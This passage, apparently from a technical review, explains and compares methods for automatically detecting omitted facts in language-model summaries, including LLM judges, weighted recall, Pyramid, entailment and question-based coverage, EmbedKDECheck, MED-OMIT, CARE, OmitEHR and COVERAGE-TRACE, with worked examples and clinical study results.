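The last column is calculated from the accuracy, precision and recall that Hussain and colleagues report. The judges found many omissions largely because they flagged so many replies, including over half of the sound ones. (The paper's text gives different figures for o3, 100% recall and 18.6% precision on omissions, which would mean that it flagged nearly every reply.) The study therefore doesn't show that the judges could reliably recognise omissions.

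Chatbot replies also lack a transcript from which to list the required facts, so a model judging them has to decide what a good answer should include. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on answers to patients' medical questions. Judges using general rating scales had an AUROC of 0.49 to 0.66 for telling incomplete answers from complete ones. Adding examples to the prompt often made them flag more answers but didn't consistently improve the AUROC.

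Models also marked 540 answers about prenatal care and young adults' mental health against checklists they wrote for each question. This is close to a set of presence checks, but the AUROC was only 0.50 or 0.51, about the same as chance. GPT-5 Mini caught every incomplete answer this way, but its precision was 34%. Since 34% of the answers were incomplete, it must have flagged nearly all the complete answers too.

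A presence check can therefore find only the omissions its list covers, and models and clinicians often disagree about what belongs on that list. When a model judge and a clinician both called an answer incomplete, they fully agreed on the reasons in only 24.6% of cases. In one case where they differed, the clinician wanted a warning about weights that could fall on the patient's abdomen, while the model noted missing advice on when to seek help and on conditions such as pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy.

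## How can missing content be detected automatically?

An automatic detector needs a way to choose which facts to look for. Most of the methods below break the source into facts or sentences, and they differ mainly in how they determine which ones matter.

### Weighted recall

The manager's summary of the invented break-in covers six of the report's eight facts, so its plain recall is 6/8, or 0.75. Weighted recall makes important facts count for more:

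weighted recall = Σ wᵢcᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Here wᵢ is the weight of fact i, and cᵢ is 1 if the summary covers that fact and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the missing logs and the unpatched server (facts 6 and 8) each have a weight of 3. The stolen password, the two servers and the lack of any sign of data theft (facts 2, 3 and 5) each have a weight of 2, and the other three facts each have a weight of 1. The weights of all eight facts add up to 15, and those of the facts the summary covers add up to 9, so its weighted recall is 9/15, or 0.60.

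Another summary might keep the logs and the unpatched server but leave out the phishing email and the attacker's domain. Its plain recall would also be 0.75, but its weighted recall would be 13/15, or 0.87.

The result depends on who sets the weights. If facts 6 and 8 had a weight of 5, the manager's summary would score 9/19, or 0.47. Two weighted scores are therefore comparable only if they use the same weights.

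### Why word overlap misses the difference

Older automatic scores count the words that a summary shares with a reference summary written by a person. Suppose the reference contains this sentence of 17 words:

> Investigators found no sign that customer data left the company, but 36 hours of logs are missing.

The table compares it with two sentences that a model might write.

| Model's sentence | Reference words it contains | Share |
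|---|---|---|
| Investigators found no sign that customer data left the company. | 10 | 59% |
| Nobody can tell whether customer data was stolen, because the logs have a gap of 36 hours. | 7 | 41% |

The first sentence scores higher because it copies more of the wording, even though it leaves out the gap in the logs. ROUGE scores have this weakness. BERTScore compares words by meaning, so it would give the second sentence more credit for its paraphrase, but it doesn't measure how much each fact matters to the manager.

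*MED-OMIT* (Schumacher, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2023) compared both scores with the number and importance of omissions in summaries of medical consultations. For GPT-3.5's summaries, the correlations were weak but in the expected direction, between −0.20 and −0.34. For GPT-4's better summaries, they were between −0.13 and 0.00, and none was statistically significant. The reference summaries may partly explain these results, because their writers had the whole consultation, including the diagnosis, while the models had only the part before the diagnosis.

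### Comparison with several human summaries

In the Pyramid method, which Ani Nenkova and Rebecca Passonneau introduced in 2004, several people summarise the same source, and annotators list the facts in their summaries. A fact's weight is the number of people who included it. The score is the total weight of the facts in the model's summary, divided by the highest total possible with the same number of facts.

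Suppose four analysts summarise the break-in. All four include facts 6 and 8, three include facts 3 and 5, two include facts 2 and 7, and one includes facts 1 and 4. The manager's summary has a total weight of 12. The six facts with the highest weights total 18, so the summary scores 12/18, or 0.67.

This accounts for disagreement about what is important, but it requires several human summaries of every source. That is feasible for a fixed test set. A manager checking one new summary has no human summaries to compare it with, and having people write them would leave little need for the model.

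### Splitting the source into facts

Dejl and colleagues developed three ways to measure coverage without a human summary. They designed them for answers to a user's question, with a set of source texts that should contain everything important. All three produce a list of covered statements and a list of missing ones, and the score is

S = covered / (covered + missing)

The first method tests entailment. One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. The method has four steps:

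1. A model splits the answer and the sources into single statements that make sense on their own. "George Orwell wrote *Animal Farm* and *1984*" becomes two statements, and a name replaces a word like "he".
2. The model rates how relevant each source statement is to the question, and the software discards those with low ratings.
3. The model takes the remaining statements in pairs and judges whether one entails the other.
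4. A program merges equivalent statements. It counts a source statement as covered if something in the answer entails it, either directly or through other statements.

The program can also produce the shortest list of additions that would make the answer complete. If the answer omits both "36 hours of server logs are missing" and "some logs are missing", the program lists only the first, because it implies the second.

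The number of comparisons grows quickly. With R statements in the answer and C in the sources, the method needs

2RC + C(C − 1)

judgments. Six statements and eight facts need 152, and ten times as many of each need 15,920. To keep the cost down, the model sees each pair without the surrounding text, which can cause mistakes. For example, it may not recognise that "the IT team has reset the credentials" covers the fact about the stolen password if nothing in the pair says whose credentials they were.

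Dejl and colleagues checked 50 of this method's outputs by hand and found that only 48% were fully correct. Karkehabadi and colleagues found that a small model built for entailment was the best of the existing methods they tested, but its AUROC was only 0.640.

A detector can be useless even with a good list of facts if its rule for flagging is too strict. Fox and colleagues tried a simple program that listed about 62 facts per consultation and flagged any note that didn't fully cover them. It flagged 98.7% of the sound notes. Setting a threshold on the program's scores lowered the false alarm rate to 10.0%, and the program then caught 20.9% of the omissions.

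### Comparing answers to questions

The second method from Dejl and colleagues uses questions instead of statements. A model writes questions about the facts in all the texts, and the software drops the irrelevant questions. The model then answers each question from each text separately and compares the answers. For the break-in, one question might be "How many hours of server logs are missing?" The model finds the answer 36 in the report but no answer in the manager's summary, so the method counts that fact as missing from the summary.

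This needs fewer comparisons, because the model only compares answers to the same question. The model also has the full text when it answers, so different wording causes fewer problems. Dejl and colleagues still had to add a unit-conversion tool, because the models were poor at comparing quantities in different units, such as miles and kilometres. In the manual check, 66% of the outputs were fully correct.

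A missing fact can still go undetected if no question covers it. The score also depends on how finely the questions divide the content. On 500 questions from a Reddit forum, the same gpt-oss-120b answers averaged 0.71 with this method and 0.83 with the direct method described next, probably because the question method split the sources into more facts. A coverage score therefore means little unless the reader knows which method produced it.

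### Asking a model directly what is missing

In the third method, a model receives the question, the sources and the answer in one prompt and writes both lists, without separate steps for extracting or comparing facts. This method was the most accurate in the manual check, with 88% of its outputs fully correct.

The larger automatic tests were less one-sided. Dejl and colleagues used two collections of conflicting texts, with answers known to reflect only some of the texts, and measured how often each method's score was consistent with that knowledge. The best direct version, using Llama 4, averaged 0.85, and the best question-based version, using gpt-oss-20b, averaged 0.81. On the collection with longer texts, however, the question-based method worked better for three of the five models. In a small sample of those results, the direct method sometimes failed to match a statement in the source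 with the same statement in different words.

The choice of model also affected results more with the direct method than with the question-based method. The five models' average results had a standard deviation of 0.044 with the direct method and 0.009 with the question-based one. A team that can't test several models first may therefore be safer using the question-based method.

### Why direct questioning worked in one study and failed in another

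The models had different tasks in this study and in the tests on clinical notes, which may explain why the results seem to conflict. In the tests on clinical notes, ordinary judges were close to chance at detecting omissions.

| | Dejl and colleagues | Fox and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Text to check | An answer to a known question | A full clinical note |
| Missing content | What some of the source texts say | One fact |
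| Model's output | Lists of covered and missing statements | A yes or no, or a score from 0 to 10 |
| Successful result | A coverage score consistent with what is known about the answer | A lower rating for the flawed note than for the sound one |
| Best average score | 0.85 | 0.63 |

The two scores in the last row are on different scales, so the gap between them doesn't measure how much harder the clinical task was. Differences in the other rows explain much of the added difficulty. A model that knows the question can use it to judge what is relevant, but a clinical note has no single question to answer. Leaving out one side of a conflict also removes much of the content, while the clinical notes were missing one fact out of dozens.

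The difference in output may matter most. To list covered and missing statements, a model has to go through the source and compare each statement with the answer, which is close to running a set of presence checks in a single prompt. The clinical judges could give a score without listing anything. Fox and colleagues got better results from a prompt that made the model list the facts first and let it reason.

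A third study suggests that overall judgments can be unreliable even when omissions are large. In *Detecting Omissions in LLM-Generated Medical Summaries*, Oukelmoun, Semmar and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4 on summaries of French surgical reports. To create the faulty summaries, they removed about half of each report's sentences before a model summarised it. GPT-4 caught 99% of the faulty summaries, whether it gave a verdict or a score from 1 to 3, but its precision was only 0.68. If half of the test summaries were faulty, as in the full collection, it must also have flagged about 47% of the complete ones.

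The results on answers and on clinical notes therefore don't contradict each other. But no one has run both kinds of prompt on the same texts, so we can only guess how much each difference contributes.

### Finding gaps in meaning without a language model

Oukelmoun and colleagues wanted a method that a hospital could run on an ordinary computer without sending records to an outside company. Their detector, EmbedKDECheck, uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words. The numbers can be treated as coordinates, with words of similar meaning lying close together.

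The detector first converts every word in the report and the summary into a point, and reduces the number of dimensions to make the calculation more stable. It then estimates how densely the summary's words fill each region:

f(x) = (1/n) × Σ K(x − xᵢ)

Here n is the number of words in the summary, xᵢ is the position of the i-th one, and K is a bell-shaped curve that is highest at zero. The density f(x) is therefore high near the summary's words and low far from them. Each word in the report gets a score:

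omission score = lowest density at any summary word / density at the report word

Suppose a report mentions a liver operation with no infection afterward, but the summary mentions only surgery. If the lowest density at any summary word is 0.02 and the density at "infection" is 0.004, "infection" scores 0.02 / 0.004 = 5. The summary's score is the highest score of any word in the report, and the highest-scoring words indicate what is missing.

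On the French reports, EmbedKDECheck had a recall of 0.88, a precision of 0.93 and an F1 of 0.91. GPT-4's F1 was 0.80 with either prompt. But the test was easy because the summaries lacked about half of the source's content. Even a single comparison between the overall meanings of the report and the summary reached an F1 of 0.80.

This method is much worse at detecting smaller omissions. When Karkehabadi and colleagues adapted it to English and tested it on summaries that lacked one fact, its AUROC was 0.501, about the same as guessing. Their version may have been worse than the original, which used embeddings trained on 32 million words of hospital text. But better embeddings wouldn't fix two of the method's weaknesses. It compares words rather than statements, so it can't reliably distinguish "data left the company" from "no data left the company". It also doesn't measure importance, so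 one unusual but trivial word can raise the score of a good summary.

### Importance by effect on a diagnosis

Schumacher and colleagues developed MED-OMIT, which measures the importance of a missing fact by its possible effect on a doctor's reasoning. A model lists the facts in a consultation and finds those the summary leaves out. It also lists up to ten possible diagnoses and groups the facts that support or count against each one.

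An omitted fact gets a penalty of 1 if the model considers it critical, 0.5 if important and 0.1 otherwise. It also gets a uniqueness score of 1/n, where n is the number of facts in the group that point to the same underlying process. If fever, chills and headache all suggest inflammation, each scores 1/3, because a doctor could still suspect inflammation with one of them missing. A fact that is the only evidence for a diagnosis scores 1. For example, eating iceberg lettuce is usually trivial, but it may be the only clue to a *Listeria* infection. The total is

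weight of omissions = Σ max(importance, uniqueness)

In one example, a summary of a consultation about tiredness and dizziness omitted five facts. The patient's low haemoglobin had a weight of 1, and her slightly reduced heart function had a weight of 0.5. Her trip to Vermont, the two cheeseburgers she ate there and her lack of breathing problems each had a weight of 0.1. The weights total 1.8, and the haemoglobin result accounts for over half of that.

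In 80% of cases, three doctors agreed with the method on whether a fact was missing, and in 89.3% they agreed on how important it was. The second figure may be too high, because the doctors started from the model's rating and could change it if they disagreed.

When Schumacher and colleagues compared eight models, weighting the omissions gave nearly the same comparison as a plain count would have. GPT-4's summaries had an average of 3.72 omissions with a total weight of 2.41, and Llama 2 70B's had 9.82 with a weight of 6.45. The average weight per omission was about 0.65 for both, and between 0.62 and 0.66 for all eight models. The weights are more useful for individual summaries, where one critical omission can matter more than five trivial ones.

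The method only works when there is a decision that the facts could change. For the break-in, a similar system could test whether each fact makes closing the case more or less reasonable. It would give little weight to facts that matter only for other purposes, and if the model were wrong about the decision, it would also misjudge how much each fact matters.

### Choosing thresholds with a known miss rate

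Any detector that gives scores needs a threshold, and choosing one by eye gives no guarantee about how much the detector will miss. *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) sets thresholds so that the average share of omissions missed stays below a chosen limit.

A model rates each sentence in the source five times for importance and five times for coverage. The software averages the ratings and shows the sentence to a reviewer if

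importance ≥ τ and 1 − coverage ≥ γ

Suppose the sentence about the missing logs gets four ratings of "essential" (1 point) and one of "relevant" (0.5), so its importance is 4.5/5, or 0.9. If all five coverage ratings are "omitted" (0 points), coverage is 0 and 1 − coverage is 1. With τ = 0.6 and γ = 0.5, the reviewer would see the sentence.

The researchers choose τ and γ using documents whose omissions GPT-5 has already labelled. The software starts with both thresholds at zero, which shows the reviewer the whole source, and then tries stricter pairs in an order fixed beforehand. For each pair, it tests whether the average share of omissions missed could be above 15%. It stops at the first pair for which it can't rule this out, and uses whichever earlier pair gives reviewers the least to read. This gives 95% confidence that the average is no higher than 15%. The method needs at least 19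 labelled documents, even if the detector misses nothing in them, because 0.85ⁿ first falls below 0.05 at n = 19.

The software has to set the two thresholds together. When the researchers calibrated only the importance threshold and then added a coverage threshold, the average share missed rose to between 19% and 50%.

CARE found 89% to 92% of the labelled omissions across five document collections. The table shows how much of the source a reviewer would have to read.

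| Documents | Source sentences on average | Sentences labelled as omissions | Sentences shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray reports | 8 | 9% | 26% |
| Doctor–patient conversations | 52 | 11% | 29% |
| Hospital stays | 115 | 49% | 62% |
| Biomedical articles | 169 | 44% | 72% |
| Discharge records | 359 | 61% | 66% |

For the discharge records, reviewers would have to read about 236 sentences, which is hardly easier than reading the whole record. Much of this burden comes from the labels, which mark 61% of the sentences as omissions even though the summaries were meant to be about a tenth as long as the source. Even a perfect detector would have to show reviewers that 61%. For long records, a stricter definition of an omission might help more than a better detector.

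The limit also holds only on average across documents, and only for GPT-5's labels. In 56% to 94% of the long documents, at least one omission went undetected. When two clinicians labelled a few doctor–patient conversations, the share missed was 6.7% by one clinician's labels and 21.0% by the other's, which is above the limit.

Three clinicians then reviewed summaries with and without CARE's flags, 75 reviews in all. With the flags, the share of omissions that either the clinician or CARE identified rose from 50.4% to 79.0%, and the reviews took no longer. But this figure includes every correct flag, even if the clinician ignored it. The share that the clinicians highlighted themselves rose only to 60.3%, an increase that could be due to chance (p = 0.08). In automatic checks of the edited summaries, omissions fell by similar amounts with and without the flags, so there is no clear evidence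 yet that the flags led to better summaries.

### Learning importance from past summaries

CARE's model has to rate the importance of every source sentence, which is expensive for long records and cost an estimated $0.87 per document for the discharge records. OmitEHR, from Lin and colleagues, also assesses importance and coverage, but it learns importance, or salience, from what clinicians included in past summaries.

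The researchers started with 5,000 hospital stays and the summaries that clinicians had written for them. GPT-5-mini compared each of the 2.9 million sentences in the patients' notes with the summary for that stay. It labelled 5.9% of the sentences as directly stated in the summary, 30.5% as indirectly reflected and 63.5% as absent. The labelling cost about $678 and only has to be done once. The researchers then trained a much smaller model to predict from a sentence and its context whether the clinician's summary would reflect it. The context includes the type of note, the section heading, the time until discharge and how often the sentence recurs.

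For a new summary B, the detector lists

O(B) = TopK(S; salience) ∩ {s in S : coverage(s, B) = 0}

Lin and colleagues selected the 100 sentences in a patient's notes with the highest predicted salience, then used a language model to find the ones that the summary didn't cover.

With the eight-fact report and K = 4, the detector might select facts 6, 8, 5 and 3. The manager's summary covers facts 5 and 3, so the output would be facts 6 and 8. With K = 1, the detector would find only the missing logs. With K = 8, it would check every fact, which would take more computation.

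Because the language model checks only K sentences, longer records add little to the cost. Checking one summary took 18 to 20 seconds and cost $0.03 with GPT-5-mini or $0.13 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Having the same model also rate importance cost 5.6 to 6.7 times as much.

For 25 hospital stays, two clinicians reviewed the ten highest-ranked candidates from OmitEHR and the ten highest-ranked from a pipeline in which GPT-5-mini rated importance. They did not know which method had produced which candidates.

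| | OmitEHR | Full model pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions per summary confirmed by at least one clinician | 5.64 | 3.32 |
| Omissions per summary confirmed by both | 2.84 | 0.68 |
| Top candidate confirmed by at least one clinician | 48% | 52% |
| Top candidate confirmed by both | 20% | 16% |

OmitEHR was clearly better over ten candidates but not for the first one alone, so a hospital that wants a single warning per summary would gain little accuracy from it. The saving was also smaller in this comparison because the competing pipeline used the cheaper GPT-5-mini for importance and Gemini for coverage. Its cost works out to about $0.26 per summary, twice that of OmitEHR.

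The review measured precision but not recall, because the clinicians didn't search the full records for omissions that neither method had found. OmitEHR probably misses many omissions. On average, its top 100 sentences included only 52% of those labelled as salient, and the rest never reached the coverage check. Much of this is due to the limit of 100, since an average record had about 220 salient sentences. Many of these presumably repeat the same facts, so the share of distinct facts missed may be smaller.

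It is also unclear how well the small model learned clinicians' judgment. Its lead over GPT-5-mini was small (AUROC of 0.828 to 0.806) and depended on GPT-5-mini's own labels. On 300 sentences that clinicians labelled, GPT-5-mini scored higher (0.857 to 0.820), though that difference could be due to chance. A model trained on past summaries will also learn their omissions. If analysts rarely mentioned missing logs in their incident summaries, a detector trained on those summaries would rank the 36-hour gap low.

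### Changing one fact in the source

COVERAGE-TRACE, from Karkehabadi and colleagues, tests whether a summary depends on a particular fact. Someone changes that fact in the source, and a language model calculates how probable the original summary is before and after the edit. For example, if the edit changes 36 hours of missing logs to 12, a summary that says 36 hours becomes less likely. A summary that never mentions the logs should be about as likely as before.

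The model doesn't write anything. The software gives it the source X and then the summary S one token at a time, and records the probability of each token. The average log-probability of the summary's T tokens is

ℓ(S | X) = (1/T) × Σ log p(sₜ | X, earlier tokens of S)

If X′ is the source with the changed fact, the effect of the change is

Δ = ℓ(S | X) − ℓ(S | X′)

The researchers repeat this with up to three replacements, such as 12 hours, two days and a week, and average the effects. The omission score is −Δ, so a higher score is stronger evidence that the fact is missing.

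Suppose the average log-probability of a summary that mentions the 36 hours falls from −1.20 to −1.32, so Δ is 0.12 and the score is −0.12. If the average for the manager's summary falls only from −1.25 to −1.26, its score is −0.01. This score is higher, which correctly suggests that the manager's summary leaves the fact out.

The AUROC of 0.764 to 0.825 given earlier came from a test on 80 pairs of meeting summaries, using four open models and several replacements per fact. With only one replacement per fact, the AUROC was 0.713 to 0.779.

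They also ran several controls. Each range in the table covers the same four models.

| Change to the source | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Replace the chosen fact once | 0.713–0.779 |
| Delete the chosen fact | 0.731–0.787 |
| Use a replacement meant for another example | 0.533–0.553 |
| Delete an unrelated passage | 0.493–0.527 |
| Replace the fact once, then adjust for paraphrase | 0.591–0.624 |

The method therefore responds to the chosen fact rather than to edits in general. Deleting the fact worked about as well as replacing it, so carefully written replacements may not be worth the effort unless there are several.

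The last row shows the main problem, which is that the method responds to wording as well as meaning. Changing "simple" to "straightforward" keeps the meaning, but it can still make a summary that contains the word "simple" less likely. When the researchers subtracted the average change that such paraphrases caused, the AUROC fell to about 0.6. The fair comparison is with the single-replacement results, not with the higher scores from several replacements, and even that comparison is inexact because four pairs had no usable paraphrase. Much of the original signal evidently came from shared wording, so the method might wrongly report an omission when a summary states a fact in different words from the source.

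The test also makes omission look simpler than it is. Some of the supposed omissions only made the wording vaguer, such as "a large share" in place of "nearly three quarters". The researchers also found construction faults in 12 of the 80 pairs, though removing those pairs hardly changed the results. The method worked best on quantities, with an AUROC of 0.888 for single replacements, and less well on the reasons for a decision, at 0.719.

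COVERAGE-TRACE can't choose which facts to check, so another method must supply the list. It also needs the probability of every token in a given text, so it can't be used with services that return only written answers. Once a list exists, it is simpler to ask a model whether each fact is present. The researchers included yes-or-no judgments from an older 14-billion-parameter model in one comparison, but they didn't test a current leading model on that question.

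### What each method needs and misses

None of these studies ran all the methods on the same summaries, so the reported scores can't be used to rank the methods. It is easier to compare what each method requires and what it fails to detect.

| Method | What it needs | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | A reference summary | Important facts in few words; facts in different wording |
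| Pyramid | Several human summaries of the same source | Facts that none of the writers included |
| Facts and entailment | A model and many comparisons | Matches that depend on context |
| Questions and answers | A model and good questions | Facts that no question covers |
| Direct request for missing statements | One call to a capable model | Matches in long texts with different wording |
| EmbedKDECheck | Word embeddings and some labelled summaries for tuning | Single facts; negation; differences in importance |
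| MED-OMIT | A model that can suggest diagnoses | Facts that matter for reasons other than the diagnosis |
| CARE | At least 19 labelled documents similar to the new ones | A limited average share of omissions, possibly including critical ones |
| OmitEHR | Thousands of past records with human summaries | Facts outside the top K; facts that past writers usually left out |
| COVERAGE-TRACE | A chosen fact, edited sources and token probabilities | Vague wording in place of an exact fact; any fact nobody chose to test |
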